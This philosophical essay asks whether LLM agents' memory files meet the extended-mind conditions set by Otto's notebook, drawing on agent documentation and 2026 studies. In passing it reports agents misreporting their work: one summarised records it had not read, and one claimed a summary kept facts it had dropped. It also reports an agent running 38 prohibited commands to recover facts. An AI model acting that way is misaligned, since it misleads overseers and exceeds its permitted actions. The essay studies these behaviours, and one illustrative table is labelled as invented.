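# Do a Language-Model Agent's Memory Files Meet the Conditions of Otto's Notebook?

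## Otto's notebook and the memory files of language-model agents

The extended mind thesis, a position in the philosophy of mind, holds that some of a person's mental states can consist partly of things outside the body, such as the writing in a notebook, when those things serve the function that memory or reasoning would otherwise serve inside the head. Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced the thesis in 1998 in *The Extended Mind*, where they argued that Otto, an imagined man with Alzheimer's disease, keeps some of his beliefs in a notebook.

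A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can read, decide and act over many steps. The model carries nothing over from one session to the next, so the agent depends on written notes more heavily than Otto does. Developers therefore give agents memory files, which store text for later sessions to read. These files resemble Otto's notebook at first sight, but whether they meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions depends on how the software treats each file and on what one takes the agent to be.

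### Inga, Otto and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers lead up to Otto with the computer game Tetris, in which a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. The player can rotate the shape mentally, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300 (100 for the rotation and 200 to select the button). David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who reported these figures, also found that players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. In those cases, rotating the shape on the screen serves the same purpose as rotating it mentally.

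Clark and Chalmers draw a general rule from such cases. If a part of the world functions as a process in some task, and we would call that process part of the person's thinking without hesitation if it went on inside their head, we should also call it that where it actually is. Clark names this the Parity Principle in *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis, and treats it as a rule of thumb. Under this rule, being outside the skull and skin is not enough to disqualify a process, so an opponent who wants to treat the button differently from a brain implant with the same function has to find some other difference between the two.

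The argument so far concerns processes, and someone could accept it while insisting that beliefs stay in the head. Clark and Chalmers use the story of Otto and Inga to answer that objection. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed that it was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Philosophers call this a standing belief, one that a person has even when not thinking of it, as most people have beliefs about their own address while asleep. Otto carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks up what he needs. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the museum's address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto, too, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

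Their argument depends on how we explain what people do. Nobody says that Inga believed only that her memory held the address, and formed a belief about the street when she consulted it, because the extra step explains nothing. They argue that it explains nothing in Otto's case either, since he uses his notebook as unthinkingly as she uses her memory. A sceptic can still say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. Clark calls this description the "Otto 2-step" and reports that it is still the most common response to the story.

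Clark and Chalmers also describe a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there. They conclude that the twins have different beliefs even though their brains are identical. An awkward consequence is that anyone who can change what is in the notebook may be able to change what its owner believes.

Clark likens the notebook to biological memory in what happens at retrieval, when the information starts to guide what Otto says, infers and does. Critics deny that playing a similar role is enough to make something a belief. Clark does not claim that the notebook works like biological memory in other respects, such as the way memories shift and merge in storage. Nor does he claim that the notebook thinks. He writes that on its own it is no more a cognitive system than a single neuron is.

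### The two lists of conditions

Clark and Chalmers designed Otto as an easy case. They also ask about a Filofax, the internet and a notebook that someone has tampered with, but give no blanket answer. They identify four features of Otto's situation that make the notion of belief apply so well. Clark's later paper lists three.

| | Four features (1998) | Three criteria (later paper) |
|---|---|---|
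| Consultation | The notebook is "a constant in Otto's life": where its information would be relevant, "he will rarely take action without consulting it" | First criterion: "reliably available and typically invoked" |
| Availability | The information is "directly available without difficulty" | Third criterion: "easily accessible as and when required" (the first criterion also covers part of this) |
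| Automatic endorsement | "upon retrieving information from the notebook he automatically endorses it" | Second criterion: "more-or-less automatically endorsed" |
| Past endorsement | The information "has been consciously endorsed at some point in the past", and is there "as a consequence of this endorsement" | None |

The lists do not match one to one. Clark's first criterion combines having the notebook to hand with looking in it, which the 1998 list keeps apart, and his third is again about ease of access. Availability means that the information is within easy reach when it matters, and consultation means that the person looks before acting. The distinction is worth keeping because a notebook can sit in a coat pocket all day without anybody opening it. Clark explains his first criterion in terms of consultation, saying that Otto won't answer that he doesn't know something until he has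 checked.

Automatic endorsement means accepting retrieved information without first checking it. By Clark's standard, Otto should find what he reads about as trustworthy as something he clearly remembers, and he should not usually scrutinise it as he might another person's opinion.

Clark's later list of three criteria omits past endorsement. He presents the list as a restatement of what the 1998 paper offered and does not remark on the omission, though he and Chalmers had already called the status of that feature arguable. The omission matters a good deal for agents, whose files often contain entries that their reader never wrote.

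Neither list is a strict definition. In the 1998 paper, the word "belief" applies less clearly as a case loses more of the features. Someone who hardly ever acts without checking a Filofax is much like Otto, but the entries count less clearly as beliefs if the person often says "I don't know" without opening it. In between, there may be no fact of the matter, or the answer may depend on the standards of whoever is asking. Clark calls his own criteria "rough-and-ready" and applies them to a few examples. He says a brain implant meets them but a book in his home library does not. He also excludes Google on a phone, because people don't automatically endorse what it returns. Other people usually don't meet the criteria either, though he allows for rare exceptions.

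The Google case shows that a resource can be constantly available and still not be trusted enough. A memory file could likewise be strong on one feature and weak on another, and a simple verdict of pass or fail would hide that.

### How an agent remembers between sessions

Suppose a software team uses a coding agent, and one of the agent's memory files contains the entry "Deploy from the release branch, not from main." A branch is one of several parallel versions of a program's code. In this team, "main" holds work in progress and "release" holds the version that has passed testing. To deploy a version is to put it on the servers that customers use. The entry is phrased as an order, whereas Otto's is phrased as a statement. The corresponding belief would be that this team deploys from the release branch.

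The agent's language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for turning input text into output text. The weights are set during training and do not change in ordinary use. They hold a great deal of general knowledge, including what a branch is, but nothing about a habit that this team adopted last month.

At any one step, the model can take into account only the text in its context window. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, which documents memory in the coding agent Claude Code, states that each session begins with a fresh window. Similarly, according to AWS's *Add memory to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore agent*, agents without a memory feature have no knowledge of earlier conversations.

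The scaffold, which is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and stores its files, therefore has to put text into the window. According to Anthropic, before the user of Claude Code types anything, the scaffold loads the instruction file, the agent's saved notes, the names of some of its tools and short descriptions of the procedures available to it. The user then asks the agent to deploy today's fix. The scaffold sends the accumulated text to the model, and the model returns more text, which may include a request to run a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the window and calls the model again, repeating this cycle until the task is finished.

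Even a single conversation depends on stored records for its continuity. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, points out that the client software keeps the whole history and sends it again with every call, although the user sees only one message go in and one come out.

An instance, meaning one run of the model with its own context, ends when the session ends, but the files remain on the disk. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, but it keeps the notes in its memory directory until a person or Claude edits or deletes them. The next day, a new instance starts from the same weights. If the deployment entry is in a file that the scaffold loads, it reappears in the context window. If nobody saved it, the new instance has no trace of it, even though the previous instance had it in its context.

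This puts the agent in a harder position than Otto, whose disease Clark describes as mild and who uses the notebook when his own memory fails. The agent is more like Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, whose case opens Clark's paper. Leonard cannot form new memories, so he pieces his life together from notes, annotated Polaroids and, for the most important facts, tattoos. The agent's weights are like Leonard's memories from before his injury, and both the agent and Leonard rely on written records for anything that happened later.

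### Four kinds of memory

The deployment entry could be stored in any of four places, which differ in who writes the text and how it reaches the model.

People usually write instruction files, although Claude Code has a command that makes Claude draft one from the project's code. In Claude Code the file is called CLAUDE.md, but a file named AGENTS.md, the name that other coding agents use, can load in its place. A team usually keeps the file with the project's code so that every member's sessions start from the same text. An organisation can add its own file, which individual users cannot switch off. Anthropic's sample for such a file includes the rule "Never push directly to main", which is similar to the deployment entry. The scaffold loads the project's main instruction file in full at the start of every session. Anthropic describes the text as context that Claude tries to follow, with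 no guarantee of strict compliance, and refers anyone who needs certainty to settings that the scaffold enforces.

The agent also writes its own notes, a feature Anthropic calls auto memory and turns on by default. As it works, Claude saves the user's role and preferences, corrections, project decisions and deadlines, and places to look for outside information. It leaves out whatever it can derive from the code and whatever the instruction file already covers. If a developer corrects the agent by telling it that deployments go out from release, Claude may well save that in a note. An index with one line per note loads at the start of each session, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. The notes themselves stay on disk until Claude opens them, so Claude may see a note's line in the index without seeing its details.

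OpenAI's *Memories* describes a variant for the coding agent Codex in which the software, not the instance doing the work, produces the notes. After a conversation has been idle for a while, the software has a model extract what may be useful later and merges the results into files for future sessions. OpenAI advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or in project documentation, and to treat generated memories as a helpful aid to recall. By that advice, the deployment rule should not be kept only in the generated files.

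When a conversation grows too long for the window, the scaffold replaces older turns with a summary, a step that developers call compaction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes the summary, and either the application or Anthropic's programming interface decides when. OpenAI offers a similar service, which starts once the conversation passes a set number of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns the result in encrypted form. A summary normally serves only the session that produced it, so it is a memory file only in a loose sense, but later steps rely on it for everything that has dropped out of the window. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, so the deployment rule is more secure in that file than in a message the user typed, which survives only if the summary includes it.

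An instance may also be unable to report where such a summary came from. Waites set the compaction threshold to zero, so that a single message triggered compaction, which reduced 3,404 tokens to 541. When he asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, it said no. It described the summary in its context window accurately but wrongly explained it as a briefing that the system had supplied at the start. When Waites added a line to the input giving the number of compactions so far, the same model answered correctly. This was one informal trial, but it shows that an instance may have little evidence for telling one source of text from another.

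Searchable stores hold records of past interactions, and the model sees only those that a search brings back. Amazon's cloud division sells one under the name AgentCore Memory. The writing happens in the background, where, as AWS describes it, a process extracts information from stored conversations and consolidates it with the records already there. For the reading, AWS's *Retrieve memory records* specifies a query of up to 10,000 characters, to which the system returns matching records, ten by default and 100 at most on a page. Each comes with a relevance score. The system represents the query and the record as lists of numbers, called embedding vectors, that capture something of their meaning, and it derives the score from the cosine of the angle between them:

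$$\cos\theta = \frac{q \cdot r}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the query's vector and $r$ is the record's, and a higher value means that the two point in more similar directions. The developer can then have the scaffold add the retrieved records to the agent's context. The deployment entry therefore reaches the model only if a search takes place and the query's vector is close enough to the entry's. A search about a failing test would probably not retrieve it.

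### What stands in Otto's place

Otto writes, carries and reads his notebook himself. With an agent, a developer or an earlier instance may have written the entry, the scaffold fetches it, and the current instance acts on it. So we need to identify the supposed believer before we can ask whether the agent believes that deployments go out from release.

The model's weights could be the counterpart of Otto. They persist from one session to the next, as Otto persists from one day to the next, and what the model can do with a note depends on them. But a developer runs the same weights for many customers at once, and one team's file may give release as the branch to deploy from while another's gives main. If the weights are Otto, he has a vast number of notebooks that contradict each other, and only a few of them are available in any one session.

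The instance is a more natural choice in one way, since it does the reading and the acting, as Otto does when he looks up the museum. But an instance may last only twenty minutes, whereas Clark and Chalmers could call the notebook a constant in Otto's life because he had years to come to depend on it. The instance also did not write the entry it reads, unless that entry dates from the same session.

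The remaining candidate for the agent is the model together with its scaffold and files. This larger system lasts, and its parts do the writing, fetching and reading. But the file is then already part of the agent, so asking whether it extends the agent's mind starts to resemble asking whether Inga's memory extends her mind.

Clark and Chalmers might not see this as a problem. At the end of their paper, they argue that Otto himself is best understood as an extended system, a coupling of the organism and its outside resources, and that anyone who consistently resists this must shrink the self to its current thoughts. Otto is therefore both the organism that opens the notebook and the larger system that has the belief. An agent may need the same distinction, between an instance that consults the file and something wider that holds the belief.

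Engineers can leave open what counts as the agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers move memory and skills out of the model and into the software around it, cites Clark and Chalmers for the idea that the boundary between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance. It expressly declines to make the stronger claims about what exists. But whether memory files meet the conditions on Otto's notebook depends on what we count as Otto. Suppose one instance accepted the deployment rule on Monday and saved it, and another reads it on Thursday. Otto has previously endorsed the rule if he is the whole system, but not if he is only Thursday's instance.

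## Reliable availability: whether the file is at hand and consulted

The deployment entry fails the availability condition if the scaffold can't easily load it into the context window. Even if the agent could open the entry with one command, it fails the consultation condition if the agent deploys from main without reading it. Otto's notebook meets both conditions well but not perfectly, and Clark and Chalmers discuss how much imperfection they would accept.

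Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that Otto's access is intermittent, since he can't consult the notebook in the shower or read it in the dark. They reply that Inga's beliefs don't disappear when she is asleep or drunk either. The information has to be easily available in most of the situations where it is relevant, and Otto rarely needs the museum's address in the shower. They concede that there might be a problem if the notebook were often missing when he needed it. By this standard, a brief outage of the memory service when nobody is deploying doesn't affect the deployment entry's status, but the status is weakened if the service is usually down when the team deploys.

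Clark and Chalmers do not require retrieval to be fast. In their example, Inga's friend Lucy has a memory with only a slow connection to the rest of her mind, but she still clearly believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. They hesitate to credit her with the belief only if she has to struggle to retrieve the address, with mixed results, or needs a psychotherapist's help.

The Filofax owner often answers "I don't know" without looking, even though the Filofax is at hand, so the case concerns consultation. In a footnote, Clark and Chalmers add that we could understand reliable consultation as a disposition, meaning what the person would do in a relevant situation, without requiring a history of doing it. That reading suits agents, because an instance that started a minute ago has no history of consulting anything. Researchers can also measure a disposition by starting many sessions from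 the same point and counting how often the agent consults its files.

### Access time

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, treat availability as a limit on access time. Their agent works in steps, each of which is one call to the model, and it may look things up during a step. Suppose a designer lets memory take up at most a share $\beta$ of the total running time. Let $r$ be the time the model spends reasoning in one step, $c$ the time one look-up takes and $f$ the number of look-ups per step. A step then lasts $r + fc$, of which $fc$ goes to memory. Setting $fc/(r+fc)$ equal to $\beta$ and solving for $f$ gives the largest number of look-ups per step that the designer can afford:

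$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $r = 1$ second, the first factor is 1/9. If the store runs inside the agent's process and a small local model computes the embedding vectors, a look-up takes about 116.6 microseconds and $f_{\max}$ is about 953. If both the store and the embedding service are on a network, a look-up takes about 312 milliseconds and $f_{\max}$ is about 0.36, which is less than one look-up per step. The embedding service alone takes about 200 of those milliseconds, so pairing it with the fast store still gives an $f_{\max}$ of only 0.55.

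Khan and Lipizzi conclude that a store is eligible to be part of an agent's working memory, the information it is using in its current task, when a look-up is fast compared with a reasoning step. This would be too strict as a condition on Otto's notebook, because Otto takes seconds to find a page and the notebook would fail. Khan and Lipizzi accept this result and classify the notebook as extended long-term memory. A standing belief about which branch to deploy from only has to come to mind before the deployment. The networked store's 312-millisecond look-up is fast enough for that, so the store, like Lucy's memory, meets the availability condition.

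A slow store can still reduce consultation, because it gives the designer a reason to allow fewer look-ups. Khan and Lipizzi tested this by changing only the store's delay for an agent that sorted 24 security alerts over four turns. Half the alerts were reworded duplicates of earlier ones, and the model could see only the last four exchanges. Before each investigation, the scaffold checked the store for an earlier investigation of the same incident. Look-ups were limited to a total of 100 milliseconds per turn, and when there wasn't enough time left for another, the remaining investigations went ahead unchecked.

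| Added delay per look-up | Look-ups that fitted the budget, per run | Redundant investigations, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4–1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.0–4.4 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 |

The figures are means over five sets of alerts, and the ranges cover two small GPT-5 models. The difference between no delay and 110 milliseconds has a p-value of 0.0079, the lowest possible with five sets per condition. The answer was correct whenever the scaffold queried the store, so all the errors came from checks that never took place.

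The size of the effect depends on the budget, although even 500 milliseconds per turn left 1.6 redundant investigations at the longest delay. A simpler arrangement did nearly as well as the fast store. When the scaffold copied the store's contents into the context window once at the start of each turn, the agent carried out only 0.4 to 0.6 redundant investigations. A slow store can therefore serve an agent well if the scaffold reads it early enough. (Khan develops the fast store used in these tests.)

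### Entries that a search misses

An agent with a searchable store may search it and still not find the entry. Khan and Lipizzi's other main experiment shows how this happens. Early in a six-turn conversation, a user planning a trip mentions five lasting constraints, including that the traveller is vegetarian, and at the end asks the agent to list them. The model sees only the last four messages, so it can no longer see the constraints. Four GPT-5 models went through the conversation five times in each condition.

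Agents without memory tools recalled none of the five constraints when they had no special instructions or were only warned that earlier messages would disappear. Agents that had to restate every constraint in every reply recalled all five in every run, because the list stayed in view. Agents with tools for saving and recalling information averaged 3.6 to 4.8 constraints, depending on the model. The store kept all 244 items the agents saved. But the agents saved the same constraint up to four times in different words, then searched only once per run, with a tool that returned at most eight items. In 12 of the 20 runs, duplicates and incidental notes crowded at least one constraint out of the results. Khan and Lipizzi attribute all 18 misses in this condition to the agents' reading policy.

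They then made the scaffold silently discard near-duplicates before saving, and the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0. In one of the two remaining misses, the agent had never tried to save the constraint, so no reading policy could have recovered it.

The misses in the first version appear to be failures of retrieval, although Khan and Lipizzi describe them as a failure of automatic endorsement. In their data, every constraint that the search returned appeared in the agent's answer, so the agents accepted everything relevant that they retrieved. An agent can't fail to endorse an entry that it never sees. If Otto opened his notebook, read eight lines and closed it before reaching the museum's address, we would say that he hadn't looked properly, not that he distrusted the address.

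They come close to this view when they note that Clark and Chalmers's first feature includes a clause about use. They attribute both consultation and endorsement to how the developer wires the loop, rather than to the store. That may be correct as engineering, but an agent could still consult its memory without endorsing it, by reading every entry and trusting none of them.

It is less clear whether the misses count against consultation or availability. The agents did consult the store, and a second query might have found the missing constraint. But they could no longer see what they had saved, so they had little reason to think that anything was missing, and information is not within easy reach if finding it takes a second search that nobody has reason to make. A later rerun produced a simpler case. In some runs the smallest model saved facts but never called the recall tool, like the Filofax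 owner who says "I don't know".

Bad organisation can also keep an agent from finding an entry. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) proves that finding an item in a store of $N$ randomly ordered pages takes $(N+1)/2$ page reads on average, while a suitable index reduces this to at most $\lceil \log_b N \rceil + 1$, where $b$ is the number of branches at each level of the index. In his test with 500 items on 50 pages, GPT-4o-mini typically read 21 pages without an index and one page with it. When he shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell to 58%, compared with 94% for the same model with no index, although every item was still in the store. An agent with such an index is like Lucy, who struggles to retrieve the information with mixed results, and Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to credit her with the belief.

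However, an entry can be reliably available without appearing in every search. Otto's notebook is reliably available even though he can't consult it in the shower, and an entry about deployment can likewise be missing from a search about a failing test. The entry does need to appear when the agent searches before deploying, and the query "ship today's fix" may or may not be close enough to its wording.

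### Notes that the agent has to open

Claude Code's saved notes are easily available, but whether they meet the condition depends on how often the model opens them. Few researchers have measured how often agents open their own memory files.

In *Delivery, Not Storage*, which also starts from Clark and Chalmers's criteria, Saha (2026) gave a coding agent a memory store with four notes relevant to its programming task, tools to read them, and instructions about using memory. In a single run of 114 turns, the agent made no memory calls. Its code passed the tests anyway, so it may not have needed the notes, and Clark and Chalmers ask only that Otto consult his notebook where it would be relevant. In two further runs, the scaffold inserted a list of notes at the start, and both times the agent soon queried the store of its own accord. An index that is always in view, like Claude Code's, may therefore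 make consultation more likely.

Larger studies have measured how often agents open documents that someone else wrote. Yang, He and Zhou studied whether coding agents follow open-source projects' rules on AI contributions (reported in Dhuri 2026, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*). Without a reminder, the agents opened the policy file in 12 of 347 runs, or about 3%. Over 6,750 trials in *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of healthcare administration work, agents opened an average of 29.3% of the handbook policies that a task required.

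Giving an agent an explicit task can make it less likely to read its records. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), agents with open-ended instructions read the records in their workspace in 96.9% of runs. Agents with an explicit task read them in only 50.0% of runs, though they produced a piece of work in 86.0%. Some agents therefore wrote summaries of records they had not read.

None of these documents is much like Otto's notebook, which he wrote himself and knows to be useful, and an agent might treat its own notes differently. But given these figures, it is hard to assume that an agent will consult a file just because it can. Otto would not be a clear case if he opened his notebook on only three out of ten relevant occasions.

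Mainen suggests that a model may not consult a store because it "already knows" the answer. He repeated his look-up task with a two-level index and encyclopedia facts that GPT-4o-mini had probably seen in training. With 200 facts in the store, accuracy was 27%, and in the median trial the model read no pages of data. In 22 of 30 trials it used up its allowance of 100,000 tokens. With predictable number lists, the same index gave perfect accuracy. Mainen concludes that a model and a store form an extended cognitive system only if the model consults the store. If it skips the index because it "already knows" the answer, he counts it as a closed system, limited to its training.

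The experiment supports only a narrower claim. With a single-level index, the same model answered perfectly on 200 encyclopedia facts, so familiar content seems to have caused trouble mainly when the look-up took more steps. GPT-4o-mini is also an old and small model, and Mainen reported results for the newer GPT-5.4 only on random strings.

The consultation requirement follows from the first of Clark and Chalmers's features, so it doesn't depend on the experiment. But Otto presumably doesn't open his notebook for things he still remembers, so skipping the file counts against an agent only where the file contains something that the weights lack or have wrong. The deployment entry is an example, because many teams deploy from main and a model relying on general knowledge could easily assume that this team does too. A memory file is most useful where a team departs from common practice, and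 in those cases the model can also produce a plausible wrong answer without opening the file.

### Files that load at every start

An instruction file is more reliably available than Otto's notebook when the scaffold loads it into the context window at the start of every session. Access doesn't depend on the model opening the file or on a search that could miss an entry, and it takes no extra time once the session is running.

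But the deployment rule is then in the context window at every step, even while the agent is correcting a spelling mistake, which makes it look less like a standing belief. Otto's notebook is closed for most of the day. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether a person believes what is on the page in front of them before reading it. They are more definite about the Terminator, the film character whose memories appear as text in his field of vision. They think this odd form of display makes little difference to whether those memories are standing beliefs. The comparison helps only partly, because his text appears when he recalls something, whereas the deployment rule is always displayed.

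Agents make no visible use of much of what is in their context window, though. *REM* (2026) placed records of earlier work in coding agents' context and measured how much of this material they later referred to. The agents referred to about 27% of raw logs, 46 to 53% of prose summaries and 65 to 69% of documents organised by phase. But if the deployment rule has no effect until the agent comes to deploy, it behaves much like a standing belief.

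The answer also depends on what we count as the agent. Between sessions, the rule is on disk and in no context window, ready for the next deployment. For the larger system of model, scaffold and files, the rule is then like the museum's address in Otto's closed notebook. But Thursday's instance has the rule in its context window throughout, so for that instance the file is more like a briefing than a memory.

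Loading a file also doesn't guarantee that the agent consults it in the full sense of taking the information into account before acting. The nearest evidence is how often agents follow the instructions in these files. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked agents' code changes against their projects' written instructions. Average compliance was 34.0% for instructions about the development process, which would probably include a deployment rule, and 49.2% for instructions about testing. The checks were lenient, so the true rates may be lower, though half of the instructions had three or fewer code changes to check. By contrast, *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which compliance with individual policies was between 79.75% and 85.64%.

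Neither set of figures measures how often agents consult the file. An agent that breaks a rule may have overlooked it, tried to follow it and failed, or noticed it and decided against it. The first is a failure of consultation, while the last concerns whether the agent accepts what it reads. Researchers can't measure consultation by counting how often an agent opens the file either, because a file that the scaffold loads leaves no such record. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, points out that the files have no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed their rules, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed. According to Dhuri, McMillan's exploratory analysis also suggested that an agent becomes less likely to comply the more functions it has already written in the same session. If that holds up, a rule can lose influence during a session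 even while it remains available to the agent.

The amount of text that can be loaded is also limited. A line past the cut-off in Claude Code's notes index is no more available than a note the agent has to open. In the runs where Saha's scaffold inserted a list of notes, the list had room for only three of the four, and the agent had to work out the content of the fourth from the code. Zhou and colleagues observe that memory shares limited space in the context window with the written procedures that developers load. A team can therefore push an entry out of view just by adding more text.

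### Summaries of long conversations

A compaction summary stays in the context window until the next compaction, so its contents are as available as those of an instruction file. But the model may have left the entry out of the summary. Saha tested this by showing Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, ten invented facts, including a code for a build freeze and the deadline for undoing a release. He then deleted the file containing them and had the agent audit a large codebase, with a context window small enough to force 108 compactions. Of the 108 summaries, 106, including the first, contained none of the facts. The other two contained all ten because a search had happened to bring the facts back into view, and the next compaction dropped them again. In a pilot run, the model wrote in its summary that it had kept all ten facts, though the summary contained none of them.

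In a second run, the scaffold kept the same facts in a separate store and inserted them in full after each of 138 compactions. Many of the summaries still omitted them. There was only one run of each kind, and the audit did not require the facts until its final phase, which may partly explain the omissions. A rule about deployment could be omitted for the same reason, since it may be irrelevant for hours before it becomes very important.

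The agent without the store did put all ten facts in its final report, but it found them in the scaffold's saved session logs, using 38 commands of a kind that its instructions prohibited. The facts were on disk the whole time, but they were not at hand in the way Otto's notebook is. Otto can look up the museum's address without searching through records of old conversations or breaking instructions.

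## Automatic trust: whether the agent accepts what it reads

An agent can read the deployment entry and still doubt it, whereas Otto doesn't doubt his notebook. Clark requires that people trust what they retrieve about as much as a clear memory, a standard that search results on a phone don't meet. A test for agents must also compare levels of trust. If an agent follows its notes in nearly every session, we can conclude little from that until we know how often it follows a web page.

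### Measuring trust by what the agent does

Researchers could run such a test with the deployment entry, rewritten as the statement "This team deploys from the release branch." They would start many sessions from the same point, ask the agent to deploy a fix, and change only where the sentence appears. The agent could check the sentence by opening the deployment log or asking a member of the team. The comparison with knowledge from training needs a different fact, because nobody can insert the sentence into the model's training for one batch of sessions. Researchers could use a fact the model reliably gets right unaided, such as what a common programming command does. The numbers below are invented, and each row gives the outcomes of 100 sessions.

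| Where the information comes from | Acts on it without checking | Checks first | Acts against it without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's saved notes | 88 | 9 | 3 |
| A message from the user | 93 | 5 | 2 |
| A web page | 35 | 55 | 10 |
| Training (a different fact) | 91 | 8 | 1 |
| Nowhere (the sentence is absent) | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Let $u_L$ be the share of sessions in which the agent acts on the sentence without checking when it appears under label $L$, and $u_0$ the share in which it does the same thing when the sentence is absent. The effect of the sentence under that label is then

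$$T_L = u_L - u_0$$

The subtraction is necessary because some agents would deploy from release anyway. In the example, $T_L$ is 0.78 for the notes and 0.25 for the web page. The notes meet the condition because the agent relies on them unchecked almost as often as it relies on its training (88 sessions against 91). If the notes had figures close to those for the web page, the notes would fail the condition, as Google does.

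A third possibility is that the agent also relies on the web page unchecked in 85 sessions. The notes would still meet the condition, but so would almost anything else the agent read, and the condition would no longer help separate memory from other information. Clark's reason for excluding Google would also not apply to this agent.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used a similar subtraction to study 13 models whose weights are publicly available. They showed each model two tables about a fictional person, place or product that disagreed on one detail, and asked for that detail. They recorded the probability that the model gave to one of the answers, $A$, first without sources and then with a source attached to each table:

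$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

A positive value means that the source behind $A$ added more support than the source behind the other answer. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. The same calculation would work with "your saved notes" and "a web page" as the two sources.

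Asking an agent whether it trusts its notes is unreliable, because models often misreport what influences their answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether eleven leading models could report that a user's suggestion had influenced their answer. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on suggestions that had mattered and on ones that hadn't) was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50. Most of the models failed to mention suggestions that had influenced them. Schuster and colleagues also asked their models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference was the opposite of the one they showed when answering questions.

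### Accepting, obeying and continuing

An agent that reads the entry and then deploys from release may have accepted the entry as true, obeyed it as an instruction, or merely produced text that fits the words in its context. It can run the same command in all three cases.

The condition requires only acceptance. Otto uses his notebook entry to get to 53rd Street because he wants to see the exhibition. If he wanted to avoid the museum, he would use the same entry to stay away from 53rd Street. A person can use accepted information for whatever purpose they have, whereas an order specifies the action. Following an order also doesn't require acceptance, since a new employee can follow a rule in the company handbook while thinking it is years out of date.

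The difference between accepting an entry and only obeying it shows when the task changes. Suppose a developer added a bug to the main branch this morning and the user asks whether customers are affected yet. An agent that has accepted that the team deploys from the release branch can infer that they probably aren't. An agent that only obeys the entry would deploy correctly but might get this question wrong, because it has no instruction for answering it.

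Continuing is peculiar to language models. They learn by predicting which text comes next, so words in the context window can influence the output even when they are irrelevant to the question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, who placed irrelevant passages in front of questions that models could answer from training. In over 60% of cases across six models, the model no longer gave its trained answer. If a model stops giving its trained answer about a film's director after reading a passage on medieval poetry, it hasn't accepted a new claim about the film. Researchers can control for this by adding sessions in which the deployment sentence is about a different team. If the agent still deploys from release more often than usual, it is probably continuing the text.

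A scaffold can also act on an entry without the model judging it. Khan and Lipizzi argue that their security-alert agent satisfied automatic endorsement "by construction", since the scaffold consulted the store before every action and acted on the result. That reasonably describes the larger system of model, scaffold and files, but the model instance itself accepted nothing, because the scaffold had already made the decision.

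### How models learn to rank instructions

Developers train models to obey some sources over others. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described one method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the developer's system message (standing instructions at the start of the input) above the user's messages, and both above the output of tools such as web search. They then trained a model on examples in which lower-ranked text contained instructions. The model learned to follow these instructions when they were compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never seen them when they conflicted.

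A memory file's place in this ranking depends on how its text reaches the model. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, so the deployment rule has roughly a user's authority there. If the agent opens a note containing the same rule with a file-reading tool, the rule arrives as tool output, which ranks lowest. Records from a searchable store have the rank of the part of the input where the scaffold puts them.

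However, an entry with a low rank can still meet the trust condition. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, instructions inside tool output have no authority by default, and the model should treat them as information. An agent that reads "Deploy from the release branch" in a note might therefore not treat it as a command, but still accept that the team deploys from release. Conversely, a model can obey a rule in a system message without having any reason to think the rule reflects the team's practice.

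### Entries that contradict training

Text that contradicts the model's training is a harder test of trust than text the training neither supports nor contradicts. Jeripity Venkata placed one false sentence, with no source or supporting argument, in front of each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

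The models followed the false sentence somewhat less often when the conversation already contained their own answer and the user then presented the sentence as a new source. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models in the study also followed the false sentence less often when it contradicted a well-known fact than when it contradicted an obscure one. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, followed it in 84.6% of cases for the least-known subjects and 53.8% for the best-known.

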